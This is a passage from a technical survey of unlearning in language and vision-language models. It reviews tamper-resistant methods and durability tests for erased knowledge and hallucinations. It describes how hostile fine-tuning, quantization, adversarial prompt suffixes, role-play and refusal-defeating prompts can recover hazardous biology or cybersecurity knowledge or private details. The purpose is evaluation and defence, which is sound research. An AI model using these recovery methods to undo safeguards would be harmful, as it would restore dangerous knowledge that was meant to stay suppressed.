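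The side effects can also be large. On LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, AdvGA lowered recall of the target facts from 52.4 to 30.2 compared with plain gradient ascent, but it also lowered recall of neighbouring facts from 41.4 to 24.3 and a factuality score from 48.7 to 28.8. These drops are hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' claim that their methods have almost no impact on general capabilities.

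Perturbing early layers worked best, while perturbing the word embeddings had no effect. Using too few or too many attack steps weakened the forgetting, but even a random perturbation with no attack steps beat ordinary NPO. Some of the benefit therefore comes from noise rather than from searching for a worst-case perturbation, although this check used only one unlearned model.

The automated prompt attack raised recall nearly twice as much in models trained with ordinary NPO as in those trained with AdvNPO. Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune the models afterwards, so their experiments do not show whether the models resist relearning.

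### Perturbing selected attention heads

In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (AAAI 2026), Tian and Zhou also perturb activations, but only where the model seems to process the unwanted knowledge. Their method, ALMPU, targets attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens.

To choose the heads, the program multiplies each head's output z by a set of adjustable factors:

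z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

A has one entry for each entry of z, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. All entries of A start near zero. The program freezes the model and trains only these factors, to make the hazardous text more likely:

selection loss = training loss on the forget set + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all entries of A)

The second term pulls the factors back to zero unless they help produce the text. Each head's score is the length of its A, so a head with factors (0.3, 0.4) scores 0.5. The program keeps the K heads with the highest scores. In the text model Zephyr-7B-beta, high scores were concentrated in layers 5 to 9. The score shows where amplifying a head helps produce the text, which may not be where the model stores the knowledge.

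ALMPU then adds a perturbation to each chosen head's output and trains the perturbation to restore the original model's predictions on hazardous text. For unlearning, it uses RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector.

The published algorithm updates the weights with RMU's loss before applying the perturbation, and then updates the perturbation with the weights frozen. Following these steps literally would produce the same weights as RMU alone. The results differ from RMU's, so the code presumably applies the perturbation during the weight update as well.

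The table shows unlearning effectiveness on hazardous biology as a percentage (higher is better). The original model scores 35.4%. The middle columns give scores after fine-tuning on samples from the forget set, and the last column gives scores after fine-tuning on 500 samples of unrelated Wikipedia text.

| Method | Before | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples | 500 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
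| RMU | 70.9 | 51.6 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| ALMPU | 70.1 | 66.7 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 68.1 |
| NPO | 70.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 72.1 | 39.2 | 38.3 | 36.4 | – |
| Gradient ascent, all layers perturbed | 68.4 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 37.4 | – |

Ten samples undid about 10% of ALMPU's forgetting and 54% of RMU's. Fifty samples undid 80% of ALMPU's and nearly all of RMU's. On unrelated text, which is closer to a routine update, ALMPU had no advantage because RMU already held up well. Perturbation also gave gradient ascent some protection against ten samples, but almost none against 50.

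Selecting which heads to perturb matters less for durability than its role in the method suggests. In a separate comparison, perturbing every head in the layer gave slightly more forgetting than perturbing only the selected heads after fine-tuning on 50 samples (43.1% against 42.2%), but less before any fine-tuning (63.9% against 70.1%). Tian and Zhou give only one figure per setting. They also report no score for general abilities, so it is unclear how much the added protection weakens them.

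### Simulating a whole fine-tuning run

An earlier method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulated relearning much more literally. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to stop publicly downloadable text models from relearning hazardous subjects over hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

TAR starts from a model that has already unlearned the material in the ordinary way. It then repeats the following steps 750 times:

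1. In the inner loop, fine-tune the current weights θ for 64 steps, as someone trying to restore the knowledge would. This gives new weights, attack(θ).
2. Compute the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, at the new weights and at points along the way.
3. Return to θ, compute the gradient of the retain loss there, and update θ with both gradients. This is the outer loop.

The objective is

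minimise over θ: λ_TR·(average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain·L_retain(θ)

The number of steps, the learning rate and the data determine how far the weights move, instead of a perturbation radius. The objective also averages over a chosen set of attacks, whereas SAM searches for the single worst change.

An exact gradient would have to account for how all 64 steps depend on θ. TAR instead treats the total weight change as fixed, as SAM does with its one-step perturbation. This approximation is less justified for TAR because the change is much longer and the inner run does not directly maximise the outer loss.

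The choice of L_TR was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues used gradient ascent's forget loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps, but the loss then fell quickly. They got lasting resistance by rewarding high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over all possible tokens. SARE may have the same weakness, because it combines gradient ascent with a one-step relapse.

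On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 70.5% to 28.1%, where guessing gives 25%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, average accuracy was only 35.2%. The same attacks raised the accuracy of the model trained with RMU from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on general questions from 67.3% to 54.7%, while RMU lowered it only to 65.8%.

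Longer inner loops made resistance last longer. Resistance also depended on which attacks the inner loop simulated. An attack that trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous text brought accuracy back to 58.7%, but only to 29.7% once Tamirisa and colleagues included a short version of it in the inner loop. Resistance to LoRA and similar methods remained uneven.

Routine fine-tuning on economics raised accuracy in that subject by five points without bringing back much hazardous knowledge. However, when the fine-tuning data included hazardous material and TAR blocked that knowledge from returning, the model's other abilities also suffered. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that ordinary users would need to keep such material out of their data.

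### What independent tests found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined defences of this kind and found that TAR's resistance over 1,000 steps depended on how the fine-tuning data were shuffled. They caution that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem and traced it to a bug that made their test attacks reuse shuffling orders from training. They also found hazardous text in the data meant to preserve general skills, which had allowed some prompts to elicit the hazardous knowledge. After they corrected both, resistance held for 500 steps but still varied at 1,000. The results above come from the corrected version.

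Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 text models in nine ways, and searched over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They measured whether models still refused harmful requests, which is a different goal from unlearning. TAR had already looked weaker on that goal in the original work, where prompts designed to defeat refusal succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model.

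On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the published TAR model's worst result was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on a general knowledge test, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format explains 0.08 of that difference. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR versions of three models themselves, average harmfulness after hostile attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not fall on the other two. Training a model against perturbed activations, a method related to Latent Adversarial Unlearning, showed no clear benefit.

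TAR did better against weaker attacks. When attacks used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, tuned TAR settings lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.39 to 0.22 on one model. Accidental relearning of hallucinations may resemble these weaker attacks more than a determined one, although a routine update can easily run for more than 64 steps.

### Perturbing the image

For multimodal models, *AUVIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) places the adversary in the input. It aims to make LLaVA-1.5-7B stop recognising a particular public figure while still naming similar people, even in the same photograph. When Chen, Li and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to erase Donald Trump, recognition of him fell from 93% to 3%, but recognition of Joe Biden also fell, to 11%.

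AUVIC trains a small network, the generator, to change the image's pixels so that the model responds more strongly to the target person. No colour value may change by more than 8/255 of its full range, which is too little for people to notice. Training also varies the wording of the prompt. The generator and the model take turns:

minimise over θ, maximise over φ: average over images of [L_f + λ·L_p + β·L_c]

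Here φ stands for the generator's weights and θ for the model's. L_f is high when the model recognises the target, L_p is high when it fails to recognise similar people, and L_c measures how much the pixel changes alter its output. Unlike SARE, the objective as written also trains the generator to disrupt recognition of the protected people, so the model is trained to preserve retained knowledge under attack.

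The program chooses whom to protect by comparing the language model's vectors for the target's name with those for a list of other public figures' names. It favours the closest matches, with some randomness. Because it compares names and not faces, it could miss someone who merely looks like the target.

Averaged over six targets, AUVIC left the target unnamed in 97.0% of group photographs and recognised other people correctly 75.3% of the time. The corresponding figures for gradient ascent were 67.7% and 30.1%. In tests with Trump as the target, removing the pixel changes lowered the rate at which he went unnamed from 93.6% to 83.2%, and removing the selection of similar people lowered it to 89.1%. Removing both lowered it to 27.4%. Oddly, a mechanism for protecting other people contributes this much to forgetting the target, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. They did not test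 whether later fine-tuning restores recognition of the target.

Erasing a person is also a simpler goal than erasing a false mention. AUVIC's model should never name Trump, even when a photograph clearly shows him. But "mouse" must stay likely when a photograph shows one, so the examples to protect would be photographs of real mice, which show the concept that AUVIC's loss would suppress.

### What each adversary could imitate for hallucinations

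Apart from SARE's one-step weight change, none of these adversaries appears to have a published test on hallucinated objects, so the requirements in the table and the estimates that follow are inferences.

| Adversary | What it imitates best | What hallucinated objects would require |
|---|---|---|
| One-step weight change | A small shift in the trained weights | Already in use in SARE |
| Activation perturbation | A hostile or unusual input; weight changes in one layer | False clauses, a suitable layer and a length limit |
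| Attention-head perturbation | Disturbance of selected processing steps | A way to find heads that respond to absent objects but not to real ones |
| Pixel perturbation | A hostile or unusual image | Photographs checked for the object, including some that show it |
| Simulated fine-tuning | A whole later update | Realistic new captions and far more computation |

Activation and weight perturbations overlap more than their names suggest. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, a weight change ΔW has the effect

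(W + ΔW)·h = W·h + ΔW·h

The model therefore behaves as if someone had added the vector ΔW·h to its activations. If ΔW has length at most ρ, this vector has length at most ρ·‖h‖. With ρ = 0.05 and an input of length 20, a limit of κ = 1 would cover every such weight change at that position. However, the activation adversary can choose a different perturbation for each photograph, while a real weight change affects all photographs through the same matrix. Training against this adversary may therefore guard against combinations of perturbations that no weight change could produce, and this may reduce accuracy. It would also cover only one layer, whereas fine-tuning often changes many.

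For EFUF's data, a natural place for such a perturbation is the output of the mapping layers, where the converted image enters the language model. Six attack steps would raise the number of gradients per training step from three to nine. If all gradients took equally long to compute, EFUF's three hours of training on MiniGPT-4 would become about nine.

ALMPU's selection rule would need to change. If trained only on false clauses, it would probably pick heads that help produce the word "mouse" in any caption. Comparing each head's score on false mentions with its score on true ones might isolate the heads that contribute specifically to false mentions.

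Pixel changes would help against hostile or unusual images, but they don't simulate a later change to the weights. Fang and colleagues tested SARE under adversarial prompts too, although its training perturbs only weights. Pixel changes would also require the vision encoder to process each altered image again, so caching its output would no longer save time.

Simulated fine-tuning most closely matches the routine updates that worry developers. The inner loop could train with LoRA on ordinary captions, including correct ones that mention laptops and mice together, and the outer loop could then penalise mentions of a mouse that isn't in the image. TAR's entropy loss would be a poor choice because it pushes the model towards evenly spread predictions, which produce nonsense, and a caption should still continue sensibly once the false clause is gone. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used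 a preference loss that kept refusals more likely than harmful answers after the attack. The equivalent here would compare a caption containing the mouse with a corrected one, so it would require paired examples, which EFUF doesn't need.

Computation is the larger obstacle. Adding 64 inner steps to every EFUF step would raise the number of gradients computed per step from three to 67, and the training time on MiniGPT-4 from three hours to nearly three days. Developers could simulate updates less often or for fewer steps, but the runs would then resemble real fine-tuning less closely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists steering, direct editing and pruning (removing weights) as later changes to a model, and a simulation built only from fine-tuning runs would leave those out.

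## How the stability of erasure is tested

Developers can test whether an erasure lasts by changing the unlearned model and measuring the unwanted behaviour again. The table lists five such tests. Most of the results below come from text-only models and concern facts or dangerous knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucinated objects.

| Test | What changes | What a pass would show |
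|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on forgotten samples | The weights, usually over a few steps | A little of the erased material does not bring back the rest |
| Split test | The weights, through fine-tuning on one part of the forgotten set | This fine-tuning cannot revive the other part |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | The weights | Training on other subjects does not undo the erasure |
| LoRA training | Low-rank matrices added to selected layers | A common, cheap kind of update does not undo the erasure |
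| Quantization | The precision of the weights, without training | The erasure survives compression |

In each case, a pass counts only if the model still works, because a ruined model cannot reproduce the erased material either.

### Measuring the rebound

The rebound is the part of the reduction won by unlearning that is lost after a later change:

rebound = (score after the change − score after unlearning) / (score before unlearning − score after unlearning)

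Suppose a model hallucinates in 50% of its captions before unlearning, 30% after unlearning and 38% after later fine-tuning. The rebound is (38 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 40%. A rebound of 0% means the erasure has held completely, and 100% means the hallucination rate has returned to its original level. It can also be negative or exceed 100%. The formula also works for scores where higher is better, because both differences change sign.

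A model with a low rebound can still hallucinate often. If another method lowers the hallucination rate only from 50% to 46%, and fine-tuning raises it to 47%, the rebound is 25%, yet this model hallucinates more than the first. The small reduction also makes the rebound unreliable, since an error of one percentage point in the final score would shift it by 25 points. Readers therefore need all three scores as well as the rebound.

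### Fine-tuning on a few forgotten samples

In the simplest test, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on a small sample of the forget set and repeat the original evaluation. Fan and colleagues did this with up to 60 samples and found that SAM slowed relapse but did not prevent it.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) apply the test to toxic language in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Toxicity, like hallucination, is a tendency rather than a list of facts, though their models are small and handle only text. They fine-tune each unlearned model on ten toxic examples and have it continue new prompts. An automatic tool estimates how likely readers are to find the continuations toxic. Some prompts resemble the unlearning data and others come from a separate collection, which helps show whether the tendency returns only on familiar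 kinds of prompts.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues propose REPO, which trains the model to make its internal vectors for toxic text indistinguishable from those for harmless text. Before relearning, GPT-2 Small had a toxicity score of 0.096 with REPO and 0.139 with NPO on prompts like those in the unlearning data. They report that REPO also withstood relearning better than earlier methods. Because the models start from different toxicity levels, a fair comparison should include the rise in toxicity as well as the final score.

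A failure in this test is hard to interpret. If a model again describes a mouse that isn't in the image after fine-tuning on captions with imaginary mice, the fine-tuning may have revived the old error or taught it again. There is also no obvious baseline for how many samples a model should need to learn the material from scratch.

### The split test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that largely removes this ambiguity for facts in text-only models:

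1. Divide the facts at random into two sets, T and V. Knowing the facts in one set must not help anyone guess those in the other.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Suppose T contains the founding year of the World Health Organization and V contains the year of an unrelated event. The fine-tuning data do not contain the year in V or any clue to it. If the fine-tuned model gives that year correctly more often than chance, the information must still have been in its weights. Fine-tuning on T can restore it because unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, so reversing the suppression for one can reverse it for the other.

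Deeb and Roger define removal more strictly than a low test score. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning procedure. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The unlearned weights must therefore give no hint whether the organization's founding year was 1948 or 1949. Accuracy on V is a practical substitute for this quantity. High accuracy shows that the information remained, but low accuracy does not prove removal, because a different attack might recover it.

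In their experiments on Llama 3 8B, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events and hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger unlearned them as plain text but fine-tuned and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so that the result would not depend on a single format. They chose the learning rate that recovered the most and averaged two runs. Their measure was

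recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Unlike the rebound, the recovery rate counts correct guesses as recovery. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%.

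*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which found little consistent benefit from SAM, repeated the split test on Llama-3.1-8B, also a text-only model. It put 80% of the questions in T and fine-tuned for 100 passes on hazardous subjects. The accuracy after fine-tuning is the highest average over ten passes, so a model cannot pass because the fine-tuning stopped too early or ran too long. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. The rebounds below are calculated from the published accuracies.

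| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned → fine-tuned | Rebound | Biology, unlearned → fine-tuned | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% → 57.0% | 98% | 29.0% → 69.0% | 114% |
| Gradient ascent + SAM | 27.4% → 57.7% | 100% | 29.3% → 62.4% | 95% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 45% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 18% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 7% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 14% |
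| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 18% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 9% |

MLP Breaking changes the outputs of certain layers on hazardous text, and CIR filters out the parts of each update that many texts share. MCU, which the same work introduces, applies a similar filter to the loss. SAM barely helped gradient ascent or NPO here. This need not contradict the results of Fan and colleagues, who fine-tuned for at most a few passes, because a defence that delays relapse can look effective after 20 samples and still fail after 100 passes. However, adding SAM to MLP Breaking and CIR gave the lowest rebound on cybersecurity.

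The 114% rebound shows why Deeb and Roger also fine-tune the original model. Besides reviving old knowledge, training on T probably improved the model's handling of the question format or revealed something about V. Comparing both models after the same fine-tuning controls for such gains.

Different starting points can also distort the comparison. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR reduced the rise in cybersecurity accuracy from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but the model with MCU had forgotten less to begin with. A second comparison therefore used versions of the two models that started at nearly the same accuracy, 23.6% and 23.9%. The rises were 15.3 and 8.7 points, so MCU's advantage shrank from 11.3 to 6.6 points.

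Hallucinations are harder than dates to split into independent sets. Researchers could train a model to stop mentioning computer mice and forks that aren't in the image, fine-tune it on captions that mention absent forks, and count how often it mentions absent mice. But those captions might teach the model a general habit of adding objects, so the return of the mice would not prove that the old error had survived. Fine-tuning on captions checked for accuracy would avoid teaching that habit, but correct captions that mention laptops beside mice could still rebuild the association that caused the error.

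### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Fan and colleagues tested whether unrelated data would bring back hazardous biology knowledge by training the model for one pass on 60 news items, 60 maths problems or 60 film reviews. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used 1,000 harmless examples from their retain set.

If a model recovers erased biology knowledge after training on maths problems, this suggests that the knowledge was never fully removed, because maths problems cannot teach biology. Researchers have to check that the training data are really unrelated, however. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, found hazardous text in data meant to preserve general skills.

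This test can give a very different result from fine-tuning on forgotten samples. Tian and Zhou's figures for a text-only model imply that RMU had a rebound of 7% after 500 samples of Wikipedia text but 92% after 20 samples from the forget set. For NPO, the Wikipedia text alone caused a rebound of 87%.

New captioned photographs don't count as unrelated data in a hallucination test, because many will show the same household objects together. Developers should therefore test with data similar to the data they expect to use.

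### LoRA training

A LoRA test uses one of the data sources above but trains only the thin matrices that LoRA adds to the model. Their width, called the rank, does not limit the size of the weight change, and their product can alter every entry of the original matrix. A LoRA update can therefore go far beyond the radius used in unlearning training.

TAR's uneven resistance to LoRA shows that results from full fine-tuning do not necessarily hold for LoRA. The results also depend on which layers LoRA changes. If it changes only the language model, the mapping layers that EFUF edited stay unchanged, and any rebound comes from how the language model uses their output.

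For hallucinations, the main example is the test by Fang and colleagues, in which LoRA training cancelled 84% of EFUF's reduction in CHAIR-S. Giving the original model the same LoRA training would make such a result easier to interpret. Suppose the training raises CHAIR-S from 30% to 38% in the unlearned model and from 50% to 52% in the original. It cancels 40% of the reduction, but the gap between the two models shrinks by only 30%, from 20 points to 14. Since training on the new captions raises the rate in both models, the unlearned model's rise is not entirely a return of the erased errors.

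### Lower numerical precision

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its group. Rounding to these values can undo unlearning without any further training. If the permitted values are 0.02 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.043 to 0.047, both round to 0.04, and the change disappears.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested the stability of erasure in text-only models by rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value. Models treated with unlearning methods that also protected their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Plain gradient ascent appeared to pass the test only because it had destroyed the model's usefulness.

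*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), also on text-only models, shows that rounding changes the baseline's score too. It rounds the weights of the original model, the unlearned model, and a model retrained without the forgotten text. The table gives recall of news articles, where lower is better.

| Model | Word-for-word recall, full precision → 4-bit | Knowledge of the articles, full precision → 4-bit |
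|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3 → 46.4 | 66.5 → 54.3 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.3 → 20.1 | 32.6 → 35.4 |
| Unlearned with MASC | 1.1 → 5.8 | 19.4 → 28.8 |

Rounding made the original model worse at recalling the articles but improved the recall of the unlearned model, which was trained with a method called MASC. This rebound is 20% when measured against the original model at full precision. The gap between the two models fell from 47.1 points to 25.5, a drop of 46%. Part of that drop comes from general damage to the original model, so neither percentage is clearly the right one. Even after rounding, the unlearned model scored lower on knowledge of the articles than a model that had never been trained on them.

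*KUDA* (2026) tests both 8-bit and 4-bit versions and finds no consistent return of erased knowledge, although its text-only models lost some general ability with 4-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also tests AWQ and GPTQ, which are more elaborate rounding methods, and reports that less erased knowledge returns with its own training method. These results suggest that whether erased knowledge returns depends on both the unlearning method and the rounding scheme.

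Rounding the roughly 21 million weights in LLaVA-v1.5-7B's mapping layers to values 0.02 apart would typically produce a change of length about 26, more than 500 times the 0.05 radius of the changes SARE simulates. Most of that change would be harmless, since its direction isn't chosen to do the most damage. But wherever the original and unlearned weights round to the same value, rounding reverses the unlearning exactly. If a developer keeps the mapping layers at full precision and rounds only the language model, the test leaves EFUF's edits untouched.

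### Recovery tests for multimodal models

Some multimodal tests leave the weights alone and try to recover the erased information in other ways. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multi-Modal LLM Unlearning*, combine three such tests. Their benchmark contains 1,000 invented people, each with a face and private details such as a profession. They fine-tune a model to learn these details, unlearn 5% of the people, and then use 650 questions about them in three ways:

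- **Adversarial prompts.** Each question appears in four altered forms, such as with "Sure, the answer is:" at the end, or as part of a role-play.
- **Questions inside images.** The model has to read the question from a picture instead of receiving it as text.
- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers each question five times with some randomness, in case a private detail has become unlikely but not impossible.

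An attack succeeds if the answer contains the private detail. Gu and colleagues average the success rates, with repeated sampling counted twice, once by question and once by answer. They also measure general capability as the average score on MMBench and MMStar, two broad tests of image understanding. The two results combine into an H-score, the harmonic mean:

robustness = 100 − average attack success rate

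H = 2 × robustness × capability / (robustness + capability)

The table gives the results for Gemma4-E4B, a recent open model.

| Model | Average attack success | General capability | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% | 46.5 | 37.3 |
| UNDIAL | 36.5% | 42.3 | 50.8 |
| ASU | 25.9% | 38.3 | 50.5 |
| IDK | 8.8% | 35.1 | 50.7 |
| FPD | 10.1% | 39.8 | 55.2 |

IDK trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten people. The other three methods train it towards altered versions of its own predictions. FPD, from Gu and colleagues, makes those versions by switching off the internal activations most strongly linked to private details.

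IDK has the lowest attack success rate because a refusal never contains a private detail. A model that refused every question would score 100 on robustness and zero on capability. An ordinary average would give that model 50 points, more than the original model's 38.8. The harmonic mean gives it zero, because a high score on one measure cannot make up for a zero on the other.

The H-score doesn't reveal less extreme refusals, though. IDK and UNDIAL have almost the same H-score, although IDK has much lower capability and UNDIAL leaks far more. In one example, the IDK-trained model refused to say what a person was wearing. Readers therefore need both components, just as a hallucination test needs to show whether a model still names the objects present.

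In a related example using FPD, the model was asked for the profession of a "Quantum Research Analyst" and answered "Wildlife Conservationist". Gu and colleagues count this as successful forgetting because the private detail is gone, but in a hallucination test it would be a new error.

A model could pass all three tests and still produce the erased content again after fine-tuning, since none of the tests changes its weights. The benchmark also tests unlearning on details that the model had only recently learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning can look more durable for such details than for knowledge from the original training, the source of many of the associations behind hallucinations.

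The attacks would be easy to adapt to hallucinated objects. Researchers could ask "What colour is the mouse?" about a photograph of a desk with no mouse, or sample five captions for each such photograph and count how often at least one mentions a mouse. They would also need to test the original model, because some attacks are weak even before unlearning. Questions placed inside images drew the private details from Gu and colleagues' original model 29% of the time, compared with 79% for adversarial prompts.

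### What a report must state

A rebound can be interpreted only alongside the details of the change that caused it. A report should give at least:

- the number of samples and their source
- the learning rate, optimiser and batch size
- the number of training steps
- the layers trained, including the rank for LoRA
- the number of random seeds and the spread of results between them

The amount of training depends on the batch size and learning rate as well as the number of samples. One pass over 10,000 samples takes 625 steps with a batch size of 16, but about 80 with a batch size of 128. With a low enough learning rate, almost any erasure would survive either run. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by searching for the learning rate that recovers the most erased content.

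Fan and colleagues' paper is careful, but it is unclear how many relearning samples they used in their tests on books and news articles. They list 75, 100 and 125 in the text, but 200 to 400 for books and 400 to 600 for news in a figure caption. The same result would be considerably more impressive with the larger numbers.

Tests should vary the seeds for both unlearning and the later fine-tuning, since chance can affect the results of either. Fan and colleagues average results over five random draws of the relearning data, which helps only with variation from fine-tuning. In *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), small changes to the unlearning settings caused large swings in the results for text-only models. One search for good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and moving to another model or dataset required up to six more. The training loss kept improving after the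 balance between forgetting and retention had begun to worsen, so the results also depend on when training stops.

If developers try many settings, choose the model with the lowest rebound and report that same rebound, the figure will probably be too favourable. They should therefore say how many settings they tried and how they chose the model. A second relearning test, with new samples and a new seed, would give a fairer estimate.

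## What the tests show for hallucination erasure

The only published tests of whether erased object hallucinations stay erased appear to be those by Fang and colleagues. They applied EFUF and SARE to LLaVA-v1.5-7B and mPLUG-Owl-7B, then tested the four resulting models in three ways:

- **Relearning.** They fine-tuned each model on 60, 100 or 140 samples of the data that had originally led to hallucinations.
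- **LoRA training.** They fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 samples from the original training data.
- **An exhaustive prompt.** They left the weights alone and asked for a comprehensive description listing every clearly identifiable object.

### CHAIR-S after relearning and LoRA training

The table gives CHAIR-S, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, on 1,600 test photographs.

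| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | 60 samples | 100 samples | 140 samples | LoRA | Exhaustive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, EFUF | 49.4% | 41.8% | 45.8% | 46.5% | 48.9% | 48.2% | 50.5% |
| LLaVA, SARE | 49.4% | 34.4% | 34.6% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 37.9% | 39.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 69.6% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl, SARE | 69.6% | 37.3% | 42.3% | 44.9% | 45.8% | 47.2% | 37.5% |

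On LLaVA, training on 60 samples cancelled 53% of EFUF's reduction in hallucination, and training on 140 samples cancelled 93%. SARE lost only about 1% of its reduction after 140 samples. On mPLUG-Owl, training on 140 samples cancelled 60% of EFUF's reduction and 26% of SARE's. LoRA training cancelled 84% of EFUF's reduction and 23% of SARE's on LLaVA, and 58% of EFUF's and 31% of SARE's on mPLUG-Owl.

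These percentages are imprecise. With 1,600 captions per test, chance alone can shift the difference between two CHAIR-S scores by more than three points either way, so SARE's true rebound on LLaVA after 140 samples could be anything up to about 23%. EFUF's rise of 7.1 points in the same test is too large to be chance, and so is the difference between its rise and SARE's.

The LoRA result on LLaVA is less clear. EFUF's CHAIR-S rose by 6.4 points and SARE's by 3.5, and a difference of 2.9 points between two rises could easily be chance. (These estimates treat every test as a new sample of photographs. If the models all described the same ones, a paired analysis would be more precise, but it would need the result for each photograph.)

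The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. For EFUF, 140 samples of hallucination-inducing data did slightly more damage than 10,000 ordinary samples on both models. For SARE, LoRA training did more damage than the hallucination-inducing data. SARE's simulated relapses use false clauses from the model's own captions, so its protection may work best against data of that kind, while routine updates are closer to the LoRA test.

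The relearning tests also use too few samples to show where CHAIR-S stops rising. On mPLUG-Owl, it was still climbing at 140 samples for both methods, though more slowly for SARE. In text-only models, SAM often delayed relapse without preventing it. A few hundred more samples might have shown whether SARE does the same.

### What people found in the captions

Fang and colleagues also had people check 100 captions from each model for hallucinated objects of any kind. The next table compares rebounds on four measures. "Human, captions" is the share of captions with a hallucinated object, and "human, objects" is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

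| Change and measure | LLaVA, EFUF | LLaVA, SARE | mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 samples: CHAIR-S | 93% | 1% | 60% | 26% |
| 140 samples: CHAIR-I | 68% | 1% | 67% | 24% |
| 140 samples: human, captions | 28% | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| 140 samples: human, objects | 59% | 11% | 36% | 35% |
| LoRA: CHAIR-S | 84% | 23% | 58% | 31% |
| LoRA: CHAIR-I | 66% | 36% | 59% | 38% |
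| LoRA: human, captions | 17% | 14% | 43% | 36% |
| LoRA: human, objects | 44% | 37% | 41% | 52% |

On LLaVA, the relapse looks nearly complete on CHAIR-S but is much smaller in the human check. There, EFUF's share of hallucinated captions rose from 24% to 29% after 140 samples, still far below the 42% before unlearning. This is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' claim that hallucinations "catastrophically resurge".

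To show that SARE is more stable, they point out that people found hallucinations in 21% of its captions after 140 samples, compared with 29% of EFUF's. With 100 captions per model, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.21 × 0.79/100 + 0.29 × 0.71/100) ≈ 0.061

or about six percentage points. The observed gap is eight, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the two models were equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, they would have needed about 450 captions from each model.

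In the human check, SARE showed little or no advantage over EFUF in durability after LoRA training. On LLaVA, the number of hallucinated captions rose by three for each method. On mPLUG-Owl, it rose by eight for SARE and six for EFUF, and SARE lost 52% of its object-level gain while EFUF lost 41%. SARE still lost a slightly smaller share of its caption-level gains because its original reductions were larger. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

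SARE still had fewer hallucinations than EFUF on all four measures after every update, but much of this lead existed before any relearning. On CHAIR-S, the lead grew after every update, for example from 7.4 to 14.3 points on LLaVA after 140 samples. In the human object count on mPLUG-Owl, LoRA training reduced the lead from 3.5 points to 1.0.

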